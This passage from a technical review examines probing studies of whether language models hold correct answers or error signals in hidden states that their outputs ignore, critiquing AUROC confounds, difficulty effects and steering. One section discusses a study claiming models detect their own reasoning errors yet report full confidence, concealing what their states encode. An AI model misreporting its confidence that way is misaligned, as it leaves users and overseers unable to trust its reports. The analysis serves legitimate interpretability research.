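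Results were weaker when Gemma could word its chain of thought freely. The best probe trained on bare sums recovered the true digit in 69% of steps, compared with 87% for the digit the model was about to write. If half of these steps are wrong, the probe may have recovered the true digit in as few as 38% of the wrong ones. Getting the model to write the value that a probe could read was also hard. When the researchers prompted Gemma to redo 178 steps that a detector had correctly flagged as wrong, the most successful wording fixed 11.8% of them.

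### Whether the probe does the adding

As the example of 17 + 25 showed, a linear probe can add two numbers that the model has not added. To get the hundreds digit here, the probe would only need to also divide the sum by 100 and subtract about a half, and the result could then be rounded. For 327 + 471 = 798, that gives 7.98 − 0.495 = 7.485, which rounds to 7. The earlier example assumed that the state encodes each number along a single direction, but linear regression did poorly at every layer, so the state apparently doesn't encode the numbers that way.

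Linear regression also failed to predict the digit that the model was about to write, which the last layers must contain. The likely reason is that the model doesn't arrange digits along a line. In the late layers, the states for different hundreds digits lie roughly on a circle, and *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) likewise found that circular probes read numbers better than linear ones. A circular probe takes two weighted sums of the hidden state h, treats them as the coordinates of a point, and converts the angle of that point into a digit:

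θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h)

digit = 10θ / 2π

Adding two numbers stored as angles generally requires products of their coordinates, which the circular probe cannot form. A neural network with 512 hidden units can approximate them, yet it did no better than the circular probe on bare sums. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, one would expect the network to do clearly better.

Sun and colleagues also ran a control to test whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5 of 26, neural-network probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could predict the true sum well until much deeper in the model. If the probes could add the two numbers themselves, they should have predicted the sum well at layer 5.

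This is good evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Learning to add from 560 training examples is much harder than learning to read a digit, so a probe might fail at layer 5 for lack of examples. Later layers could also rearrange the two numbers so that they are easier to add, without finishing the addition. The researchers conclude that the probes probably refine "partial, noisy information about the result" that the model's output layer fails to fully decode. This fits the evidence better than the stronger claim that the model already holds a finished answer.

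### A value that is already in the prompt

The task in Karim and colleagues' binding experiments involves no calculation, so a probe cannot be calculating the answer itself. The prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with k tokens of filler after each, and the model must then give the value of KEY1. In a harder version, one key receives three values in turn and the model must give the first. The filler repeats a competing word 12 times to make a wrong answer more likely. There are about 50 candidate words, so guessing is right about 2% of the time.

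The model can fail in two ways. In a gating failure, its most likely next token is something other than a candidate word, such as a punctuation mark. In a binding failure, the model gives the wrong candidate word. For Qwen2.5-3B, binding failures made up 64% of the errors in the two-key task at k = 256 and 97% at k = 512.

The researchers trained a linear probe on half of the 800 trials in each condition and tested it on the binding failures in the other half:

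| Task | Filler tokens (k) | Model ranks the right word first among candidates | Probe on binding failures, middle layer | Probe on binding failures, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 25.5% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 7.4% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Here the probe is scored only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so there is no need to estimate a minimum. Like the probe, the model's output step computes a weighted sum of the last hidden state for each word, though it normalises the state first. The probe differs mainly in its weights, which were fitted to this task on about 400 labelled trials. If the state recorded "apple" and "banana" in the same way, but "banana" more strongly, the probe would also choose "banana". The state must therefore keep the first value separate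 from the competing one.

However, the model may not connect that value to the question. If every question asks for the first value, as in the published examples, the probe can learn to decode that value regardless of the question. Its success would then show that the model retains the first value, but not that the model has identified it as the answer. Asking for KEY2 in half of the trials would test whether it has.

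Karim and colleagues also tried restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. In the two-key task at k = 1,024, this raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. Llama 3.2 3B went from 0% to 85% at k = 2,048. But in the three-value task at that distance, restating barely helped Llama (0% to 0.3%), which the researchers attribute to a collapse of gating.

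The jump from 0 to 399 is weaker evidence that the model fails to use information it holds than the probe results are, because it shows that the model can copy a nearby word. The original word was in the prompt, but it may never have reached the hidden state from which the model answers. The probe results stop at k = 512, where the probe already recovered the right word from the last layer much less often. The researchers also theorize that restating the value increases the available information. They designed controls that restate something irrelevant or the wrong value to check whether the repeated format helps by itself, but they report results only for restating the correct value.

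In these failures, the answer appears word for word in the prompt. They therefore resemble wrong answers to reasoning problems only in the last step, when the model has to report something already written. They don't show that a model can work out an unwritten answer and then fail to give it.

### The gap in nats

Karim and colleagues convert these accuracies into information with the Fano expression introduced earlier, but with natural logarithms, which give the result in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For M = 50 candidates and an error rate ε,

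Φ(ε) = ln 50 − h(ε) − ε ln 49

The model ranked the right word first among the candidates in 25.5% of trials, so ε = 0.745:

Φ(0.745) ≈ 3.91 − 0.57 − 2.90 ≈ 0.44

The paper gives this as 0.45. For the probe, with an accuracy of 73.9% and ε = 0.261,

Φ(0.261) ≈ 3.91 − 0.57 − 1.02 ≈ 2.32

The 0.45 covers every trial, including those the model got right, while the 2.32 covers only binding failures, on which the model's accuracy is zero by definition. Their ratio, about a fifth, is therefore not the share of the available information that the model used. The formula also assumes that all 50 words are equally likely to be correct. That is true over all trials but may not hold among the failures, because some words may be harder for the model and so appear there more often. Karim and colleagues therefore call the 2.32 a proxy rather than a bound.

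The reported numbers allow a fairer comparison. The model's top token was wrong in 80% of trials, and 64.1% of those errors were binding failures, so binding failures made up 51% of all trials. The probe was right on 73.9% of the binding failures. Even if it was wrong on all the remaining trials, it would be right in about 38% of all trials, compared with the model's 25.5%. The formula then gives at least 0.83 nats for the probe, compared with 0.45 for the model on the same trials.

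Both figures are lower bounds, and a pattern in the model's errors could mean that it used more than 0.45 nats. But if its wrong answers are mostly the competing word, which is unrelated to the right one, there is little pattern in them. The gap is probably real, though much smaller than the difference between 2.32 and 0.45 nats suggests.

### Comparing numbers and judging causes

Two studies from 2026 report even larger gaps on questions whose answers can't simply be copied. In both, much of the gap has a simpler explanation than the model holding an answer it doesn't give.

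In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. Linear probes on the models' hidden states were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time on the mixed-notation comparisons.

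The models answered after one worked example, while the probes read hidden states from a prompt without an example. Llama 2 7B always gave the number in the same position as the example's answer, and switched position when the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, so its 50% accuracy reflects copying a position. Because the prompts differed, the study doesn't show that the hidden states contained the right comparison in the runs where the model answered wrongly.

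The probes also learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the models were given only one. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. The probes averaged 96%, so the gap shrank from 39 percentage points to 5. Most of the original gap therefore seems to reflect a lack of training on the task. This is still a failure to use information, but ordinary fine-tuning largely corrects it.

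A linear probe can compute a comparison itself, just as it can a sum. The models' hidden states encode the logarithm of each number almost linearly, and a is larger than b when log a − log b is positive, so the probe only has to subtract. Yuchi and colleagues tested this by estimating the two logarithms separately and comparing the estimates. When the numbers were within about 15% of each other, this method did no better than guessing. In four of the seven models, a probe trained directly on the comparison was much more accurate for close numbers, which suggests that these models had compared them. In the other three, the direct probe did about as well as one that estimated the difference in logarithms, so it may have made the comparison itself.

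Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked nine models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained on stories that agree with common sense recovered the answer supported by the story at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time on the same 80 questions and runs.

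The models' yes-or-no answers seem to have had little to do with the story, although Ding and Zhang say they revert to common sense. A model that always followed common sense would get nearly all of these questions wrong, not half of them. Two of the models answered "Yes" every time, and several others did so nearly every time. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B did little better on stories that agree with common sense (54%) than on those that don't (49%).

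Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe might succeed by picking up word order, because each question has a partner with cause and effect swapped and the correct label partly coincides with the question's format. They built a stricter set of stories to separate direct causes from common causes and correlations. On Qwen2.5-14B, both the probe and the model's own answers were right every time on this set. This result supports the claim that hidden states encode causal structure, but because the model made no errors, it can't show whether the probe finds the correct answer when the model's output is wrong.

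Changing the question gives more convincing evidence. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused the other, and 99% of the time when it chose between two labelled arrows, one for each direction. The model could evidently get the direction from the story. Yet when the researchers put its choice of arrow back into the prompt as a sentence, its yes-or-no answer agreed with that choice only 11% of the time. The model may have answered about the real world, where it is reasonable to say "No" when asked whether smoking prevents cancer. If so, it misread the question and didn't necessarily form the right answer and then lose it.

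### When an answer becomes decodable

In a chain of thought, when a value becomes decodable matters as much as whether it does. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tracked this timing with small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model writes B = 2 + 3, then B = 5, then A = 1 + 5 and finally A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token and layer, using 10,000 puzzles, and counted a value as present once the probe was more than 90% accurate on new puzzles.

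Before the chain began, probes on Qwen2.5-7B recovered B in 50.5% of puzzles and A in 17.9%. Both reached 100% during the chain. B became decodable a few tokens before the model wrote it, and A only near the end. Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same order. A variable that was defined in the puzzle but not needed to solve it never became reliably decodable, so the models seem not to compute values that the solution doesn't require.

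These results also indicate that a linear probe cannot simply add whatever two digits a model has read. By the end of the puzzle, the model had read both numbers in B = 2 + 3, and the probes had far more training examples than in the study by Sun and colleagues, but they still could not reliably recover the sum until the model was about to write it. A sharp rise in probe accuracy during the chain is therefore good evidence that the model has done some computation at that point.

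Patching confirmed that the chain of thought affects the answer. When Kudo and colleagues inserted hidden states from a different puzzle at the latest relevant equation, the model's answer often changed to the other puzzle's answer. Patching at the original question had little effect in most cases. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", the digit depended on the states at "B = 5" and hardly at all on those at "B = 2 + 3", so the model apparently copied the result from its own text instead of adding again.

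When the model had to answer without writing any steps, its accuracy dropped to 77.8%, and the best probe for the answer reached 80.7%. Kudo and colleagues infer that when the model cannot solve a puzzle, there may be no decodable answer either. The two overall figures are close, but the probe and the model may have failed on different puzzles. The strongest models of late 2026 solve much harder problems without visible reasoning, so their answers may form well before any written step.

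These puzzles also show some signs that the model fails to use information it holds. Llama 3.2 3B got about 7% of them wrong, and in the published examples of its errors, the probe often decoded the correct value of B before the model wrote a different one. In one case, the probe correctly decoded B as 4, but the model wrote 0. The researchers suggest that the model may confuse computed digits with digits from the question because it stores them in similar ways. They give only a handful of examples and don't count how often these errors happen.

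### Why decodable information may not reach the output

One proposed mechanism is a preference for recent text. On this view, the correct value reaches the state from which the model answers, but the model outputs another value that appeared later or more often. This preference usually helps in an arithmetic chain, since the latest equation tends to contain the value the model needs next, but it becomes a problem when the answer is an earlier value.

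Karim and colleagues found direct support for this in Gemma 2 2B, on the task that asks for the first of three values. Removing one attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention module) in layer 25 raised the correct word's score relative to its competitor. Removing a head in layer 22 lowered that relative score, which suggests that the layer 22 head counteracts the preference for recent words.

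They also patched whole attention and perceptron modules from successful runs into failing ones, and concluded that late attention layers restore the right value while late perceptrons corrupt it. The claim about attention is well supported, but the claim about perceptrons doesn't follow, because the patched perceptron outputs came from the successful runs. If these made the failing run worse, then the failing run's own perceptrons favoured the right word more than the replacements did. One possible reason is that the last perceptrons lower the score of whichever word is ahead.

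Alternatively, the model may compute the information at too late a layer to use it. When processing a token, each layer can access earlier tokens only through the previous layer's output. If a result first appears at layer 25 of one token, later tokens can access it only in their layers above 25. Earlier layers can use the result only if the model writes it out, because a written token is fed back in at the first layer. This is one reason writing down intermediate results helps.

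Biran and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model can fail a two-hop question even if it has both facts. To name the mother of a song's singer, for example, the model must first identify the singer. If it does so only in a late layer, too few layers remain to look up the mother.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a similar mismatch in how models check arithmetic. They gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short worked solutions, some containing an error such as 5 + 8 = 16, and asked them to judge whether each was valid. They traced which internal connections affected the verdict. The check relied heavily on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare whether the numbers in the solution match. The models calculated 5 + 8 themselves mostly in higher layers, after the check.

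Such a check can detect that a solution says 16 in one line and 13 in the next. It would probably miss the error if both lines said 16, even though the model may have computed 13 in its higher layers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activity from higher layers to lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors. This supports the timing explanation, because the added activity came from the model itself and only its position changed. However, timing explains why a model may fail to catch a wrong result, not why it wrote that result.

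Yuchi and colleagues' results on number comparison fit the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Probes could decode accurate comparisons only from the higher layers, which the researchers suggest is too late to affect the answer. Across the models they tested, the accuracy of probes on the first three layers predicted how often the model answered correctly. But this is a correlation over seven models, and a model that is better with numbers overall could score higher on both measures.

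Restating a value in the text does not show whether the model failed because the value became available in too late a layer or because a competing value outweighed it, since restating makes the value both more recent and available from the first layer. Moving a late hidden state to an earlier layer should help only in the first case, while removing an attention head that favours recent words should help only in the second. Sun and colleagues tried neither on the sums Gemma got wrong, so it remains open why Gemma writes one digit when a probe on the same hidden state decodes another.

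## Internal signals that a chain of thought is going wrong

The probes on Gemma's sums recovered a correct digit. Most probes on chains of thought have the easier task of predicting whether an attempt will end in a right or wrong answer. They can score very well, and some papers conclude that models know when they are wrong. Even if that is true, a model can contain information that its answer is wrong without containing the right answer.

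### One bit about the answer

Let E be 1 if the model's answer Y is wrong and 0 if it is right. A yes-or-no quantity carries at most one bit, so for someone who has already seen Y, learning E adds at most one bit about the correct value V:

I(V;E | Y) ≤ H(E) ≤ 1 bit

H(E), the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong, is one bit only if half of the answers are wrong. At Llama's 15% error rate on GSM8K, it is 0.61 bits. If the model answers that Janet makes $26 a day and a perfect detector flags the answer, every other amount is still possible. With 50 equally likely values, excluding one lowers the uncertainty from 5.64 bits to 5.61. On yes-or-no questions, however, rejecting one answer leaves only the other.

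An error signal can come from an answer the model already holds, as with the detector for Gemma's sums, which compares two decoded digits. But errors also correlate with many other things, such as hard questions, rushed solutions and visible slips in the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. In its tests, hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers over prompt features by at most about 3 percentage points.

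### Probing intermediate answers

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought that try several approaches and check earlier results, so one chain may state several answers before its final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a model's hidden states show which of these answers are correct. They used QwQ-32B and five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three sets of math problems and one set of logic puzzles.

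The researchers split each chain at blank lines and began a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer in each chunk and compare it with the true one, and merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. Their probe took the last layer's hidden state at the end of each chunk and estimated the probability that the chunk's answer was correct. They allowed the probe a small hidden layer, but a linear probe was enough in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

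For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH (a benchmark of competition problems) and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the AUROC was above 0.9 on AIME, a harder competition, but that figure is based on only 104 answers to 25 problems.

The probes' accuracy is less impressive than their AUROC because most intermediate answers are correct. On MATH, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B classified 80% of the answers correctly. Its reported precision and recall imply that about 70% of the answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would have been about 70% accurate.

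The probes were also well calibrated, meaning that answers they rated 80% likely to be correct were correct about 80% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.03 on MATH and between 0.01 and 0.14 across all models and datasets. Good calibration makes a score convenient to use, but it is weak evidence that a probe can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A probe that rated every MATH answer 70% likely to be correct would be almost perfectly calibrated, because about 70% of those answers are correct.

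Probes trained on one set of math problems often worked on another, but they did worse on different kinds of tasks. A probe trained on GSM8K, for example, scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. If the model had a single internal signal of whether its answers were correct, a probe for it would probably transfer better.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B early on MATH, at the first answer whose estimated probability of being correct exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell slightly, to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

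They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't make full use of it. But the information the model ignored in this experiment was that an answer it had reached was right, and ignoring it made the model write more than it needed to. None of their reported accuracies with early stopping exceeds the 88.6% the model reached without it. If the model had often abandoned right answers that the probe could detect, stopping at those answers should have raised accuracy, unless stops at wrong answers cancelled out the gain.

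A probe could also save tokens just by recognising easy problems, since the first answer to an easy problem is usually right.

### Confident answers with a high error score

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models detect their own reasoning errors and still express confidence in the result. They trained linear probes on the last hidden state of finished chains for 100 MATH problems and tested them on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five sampled answers, a common confidence measure that requires five times as much generation.

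The researchers also had the model rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It gave its correct chains 4.87 on average and its wrong ones 4.55. Although these averages are close, the ratings detected wrong chains well above chance, with a score of 0.674. For 65% of the wrong chains, the model gave a rating of at least 4 even though the probe score pointed to an error.

In one of the published examples, a model is asked how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 liters a day. The model correctly calculated 260 liters a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gave the chain an error score of 0.932. Yuan and colleagues treat this as the defining case of a model that knows it is wrong but doesn't say so. But the mistake is visible to anyone who reads the chain, and the hidden states at the end were computed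 from that text. The score also doesn't indicate the right answer, 1,820.

The first-step results are harder to explain this way because most first steps contain no visible error yet. A probe on the hidden state after the first step scored 0.787, while a classifier that counted the words in that step scored 0.590. The researchers conclude from this gap of about 0.20 that the model conceals what its states encode.

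The comparison favours the probe because the hidden state also reflects the question, which the text classifier never saw. Part of the gap may therefore be information about the question. The sample is also small, and the paper gives the same score of 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840) once for 89 chains and once for 200. The researchers state that the first step reaches 98% of full-trace performance, but they compare it with a full-trace score of 0.800, much lower than the 0.953 in their main result.

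The signal appeared in nine models, with the highest score, 0.977, for Qwen2.5-72B. That score comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems, without a separate test set. Qwen2.5-72B also solved only 33% of these problems, while the 7-billion-parameter version solved 62%. The cap on chain length (512 or 1,024 tokens) may explain this strange result. If many of the larger model's chains stopped before they reached an answer, the last token alone would be enough to identify most of the failures.

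A token limit can distort such labels. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of a model's answers to GSM8K problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be parsed were correct.

Larger studies with better text baselines found a much smaller gap between hidden-state probes and text classifiers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* used 144,000 chains from each of two versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its probe scored 0.81 for both. A classifier without access to hidden states scored 0.78 and 0.77 using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The probe's lead fell short of the 0.05 that the researchers had decided beforehand to require. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier still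 improved it by 0.034 to 0.041.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, got similar results on cybersecurity questions that required recall rather than a chain of thought. Their baseline combined the prompt, the answer text, token probabilities and agreement between samples. Adding hidden states to it raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Hidden states alone predicted errors better on the open questions than on the multiple-choice ones, even though they added almost nothing to the baseline there.

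### How difficulty produces a high score

As in the transplant experiment, question difficulty is a rival explanation, because a probe that only detects hard problems would still predict many failures. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how much of a high AUROC difficulty can explain.

The correct and the wrong attempt that AUROC compares can come from the same problem or from two different ones. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

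AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so all pairs within a problem are ties and AUROC(within) is 0.5. Suppose 10% of the pairs compare attempts at the same problem, and a difficulty score correctly ranks 90% of the rest. The pooled AUROC is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86. The score would look like a good error detector, although it cannot tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same problem.

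Real studies usually have a much smaller λ. With an equal number of attempts at each of N problems, λ cannot exceed 1/N, so with 100 problems it is at most 0.01. Even a perfect ranking within every problem would then raise the first term by no more than 0.005. A signal about the attempt itself would also help to rank attempts at different problems, but the pooled score cannot separate that effect from the effect of problem difficulty. Yuan and colleagues used one attempt per problem, which makes λ zero, so their 0.953 comes entirely from comparisons between different problems.

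Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 math problems. He scored each solution by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt was right. This method reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution's text or hidden states, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published probes of reasoning outcomes. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each, it reached 0.917.

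These figures show that difficulty could account for most published scores, but not that it does. To test whether it does, Bulut rebuilt Joey David's 2025 probe, which predicted the outcome of a chain from its first four tokens with an AUROC of 0.84. The data were 256 public solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems. Pooled over all problems, the rebuilt probe scored 0.849, almost the same as the original.

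Bulut then used the same probe to compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Twenty-two problems had enough of both, with 5,632 solutions in total. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it remained at chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled score also dropped quickly, to about 0.55 after 32 tokens. Bulut's explanation is that the first few states still contain information about the problem from the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes.

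This is strong evidence against the claim that the first tokens of a chain already reveal how the attempt will end. It applies much less to probes that read a finished chain, or an intermediate answer as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Their chains often contain both right and wrong answers to one problem, so difficulty alone cannot separate all the right answers from the wrong ones. Bulut expects a within-problem test to shrink the probes' scores considerably, but nobody seems to have run it. The evidence is also limited because the hidden states came from a compressed copy of the model, whose most likely next token matched the recorded text about 91% of the time.

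Bulut also tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, and fixed the analysis in advance. Features of the problem, such as its rated difficulty and topic, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the chain raised this to 0.85. The test set had only 33 attempts, and the interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so a moderate signal is still possible.

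### Probes that recognise the dataset

Probes can pick up a question's format as well as its difficulty. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 questions to Qwen3-14B from three benchmarks, one each for deduction, generalising from observations and choosing the best explanation. A linear probe on the model's hidden states identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used regression to remove everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as the 33.3% expected from guessing.

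Part of this drop was inevitable. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so removing information about the benchmark also removes information about the label, along with any real difference in reasoning. The model may therefore still reason differently about the three types, but the original 100% isn't evidence that it does, because recognising the benchmark is enough to get every label right.

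Sahoo and colleagues did not try to predict correctness, but the same problem would have arisen if they had. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of the questions correctly on one benchmark, 91.2% on another and 93.6% on the third. A probe that only recognised the benchmark would predict correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.69. Answer formats also vary within a benchmark. Some MATH answers are whole numbers and others are long expressions, and if one kind is harder, a probe can score higher by recognising it.

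*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* removed the effects of trace length, difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number, and the probe's AUROC fell from about 0.82 to 0.73. That suggests these properties explain part of the score but leave much of it unexplained. However, nearly all the test chains in this analysis shared a problem with a training chain, so the probe could have benefited from training on the same problems.

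### Two attempts at the same problem

Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem removes difficulty and most differences in format. Three studies have done this, with mixed results:

| Study and what the probe read | AUROC across problems | AUROC within a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, finished chain | 0.95 | about 0.65 |
| Bulut, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, first 4 tokens | 0.85 | 0.50 |
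| *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, logic questions, first 48 tokens | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| The same study, GSM8K, first 96 tokens | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Yuan and colleagues sampled five chains for each of 50 problems and compared the error scores on problems that had both correct and wrong chains. Qwen2.5-3B had 18 such problems. Its wrong chains had an average error score of 0.481 and its correct ones 0.278, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, this corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(0.55/√2), or about 0.65, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The signal seems to survive this control, but it is much weaker than one would expect from the 0.953. The average score for wrong chains is also just below 0.5, the researchers' threshold for an error.

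The paper's text gives the range of d as 0.55 to 0.83, but its table lists 0.55, 0.63, 0.13 and 0.69 for the four models. The 0.13 is for Qwen2.5-14B and means almost no difference. For the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the result was −0.30 on 14 problems, so wrong chains had slightly lower error scores than correct ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. All of these comparisons use full chains, in which the error may be plainly visible. The first-step result, the most surprising one, has no within-problem control.

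The looped-model study provides the best evidence for an early signal. Its main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. For each question, the model has to decide from a short list of facts and rules whether a claim is true, is false or can't be settled. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of attempts that had not stated an answer by that point. Across 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). Token probabilities combined with features of the question did so 52% of the time.

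In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt settled on an answer sooner than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It seems to detect that the model is about to settle on an answer quickly, which tends to produce errors on these questions.

The warning that the probe detected in the model's internal states was also present in the text. A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, slightly more than the probe.

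On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%. On the logic questions, the probe scored 57% with a second version of the model, and the interval again included 50%. Neither result rules out a signal, but so far the clear result comes from only one model and one kind of question.

Bulut found something similar in a follow-up analysis. For three of the 22 problems, probes trained on each problem separately could distinguish failed from successful solutions after only four tokens, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model answered with almost no reasoning. The average stayed at chance because these three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On the problems that the model failed most often, the probes detected no signal.

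Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a predictor to estimate from the model's internal states whether each step is true, and used it to choose between alternative next steps. They report higher accuracy than majority voting over sampled answers on mathematical, symbolic and commonsense tasks. Differences in problem difficulty cannot explain this gain, because the predictor chooses between steps within the same problem. But it was trained on labelled examples, so some of its ability to identify true steps may come from those labels.

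### From an error signal to a held answer

A reliable within-problem signal would show that hidden states contain information about how a particular attempt is going. If the model still answered with full confidence, it would be failing to use that information, but there may be very little of it. An AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to about 0.14 bits per attempt if half of the attempts are wrong and the scores for right and wrong attempts follow bell curves of equal width. For comparison, choosing among 50 equally likely answers takes 5.64 bits.

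An error signal is evidence that the model holds the correct answer only if the signal comes from that answer. Suppose a model computes 5 + 8 = 13 internally but writes 16. The mismatch could produce an error signal, and the 13 could then be decoded from the same internal states. But a model that rushes its answer could produce an equally strong signal without computing 13. To separate these cases, researchers could take the wrong attempts that a detector flags and train a second probe to recover the correct value from the same states, using the controls described for Gemma's sums. If the second probe failed, the detector would probably be responding to something other than a stored answer.

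The timing of a signal also helps show whether it comes from a comparison with the correct answer. A mismatch with the correct value cannot arise before the model has computed that value, and in the puzzles of Kudo and colleagues, the final answer became decodable only near the end of the chain. Signals from the first step or the first 48 tokens are therefore unlikely to come from such a comparison. A signal that first appears at the wrong step, before any later text contradicts that step, would be a much better candidate. Most of the studies here took their signals from either the start or the end of a chain.

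Even if the model already held the answer, it might not be able to act on an internal signal that its reasoning was going wrong. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their signal to improve answers, without real success.

Within-problem tests also leave out the failures that missing information most plausibly explains. They need at least one right and one wrong attempt at each problem, so they exclude any problem the model never solves. Of the 50 problems that Yuan and colleagues sampled, only 13 to 24 qualified, depending on the model. The model had solved each of these at least once, so unless it guessed luckily, it probably had what it needed to solve them. On problems the model always fails, a high error score may only reflect the problem's difficulty, and it is equally compatible with the model not knowing how to solve the problem.

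## Attempts to correct reasoning by changing hidden states

If a probe detects that an attempt is going wrong, researchers can try to correct it using that signal. This also tests whether the rest of the computation depends on the signal, which a probe's score cannot show.

### Why a model may ignore what a probe can read

Suppose two numbers in a hidden state, x and y, both tend to be higher in failed attempts, but the later layers use only y. A probe can predict failures from x, yet changing x will not alter the answer. If the later layers depend on the state only along a direction u, adding a steering vector αw changes their input by α(w·u). This change is zero when w and u are perpendicular, no matter how well w predicts errors.

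The weights of a good probe can be a poor steering direction. For example, let x be an error signal plus noise, and y the noise alone. The best probe computes x − y, which cancels the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). But failed and successful attempts differ only in x, and steering along (1, −1) also changes y, which is unrelated to errors. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a mismatch of this kind in their probes of chain-of-thought states. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the direction in which the two groups differed was about 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

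Adding a large vector in almost any direction to a model's hidden states disrupts the model, so a steering effect means little unless researchers compare it with the effects of random vectors of the same length. If steering fails to correct an answer, this shows only that the specific change did not work at the layers and tokens where they applied it.

### Four uses of an error signal

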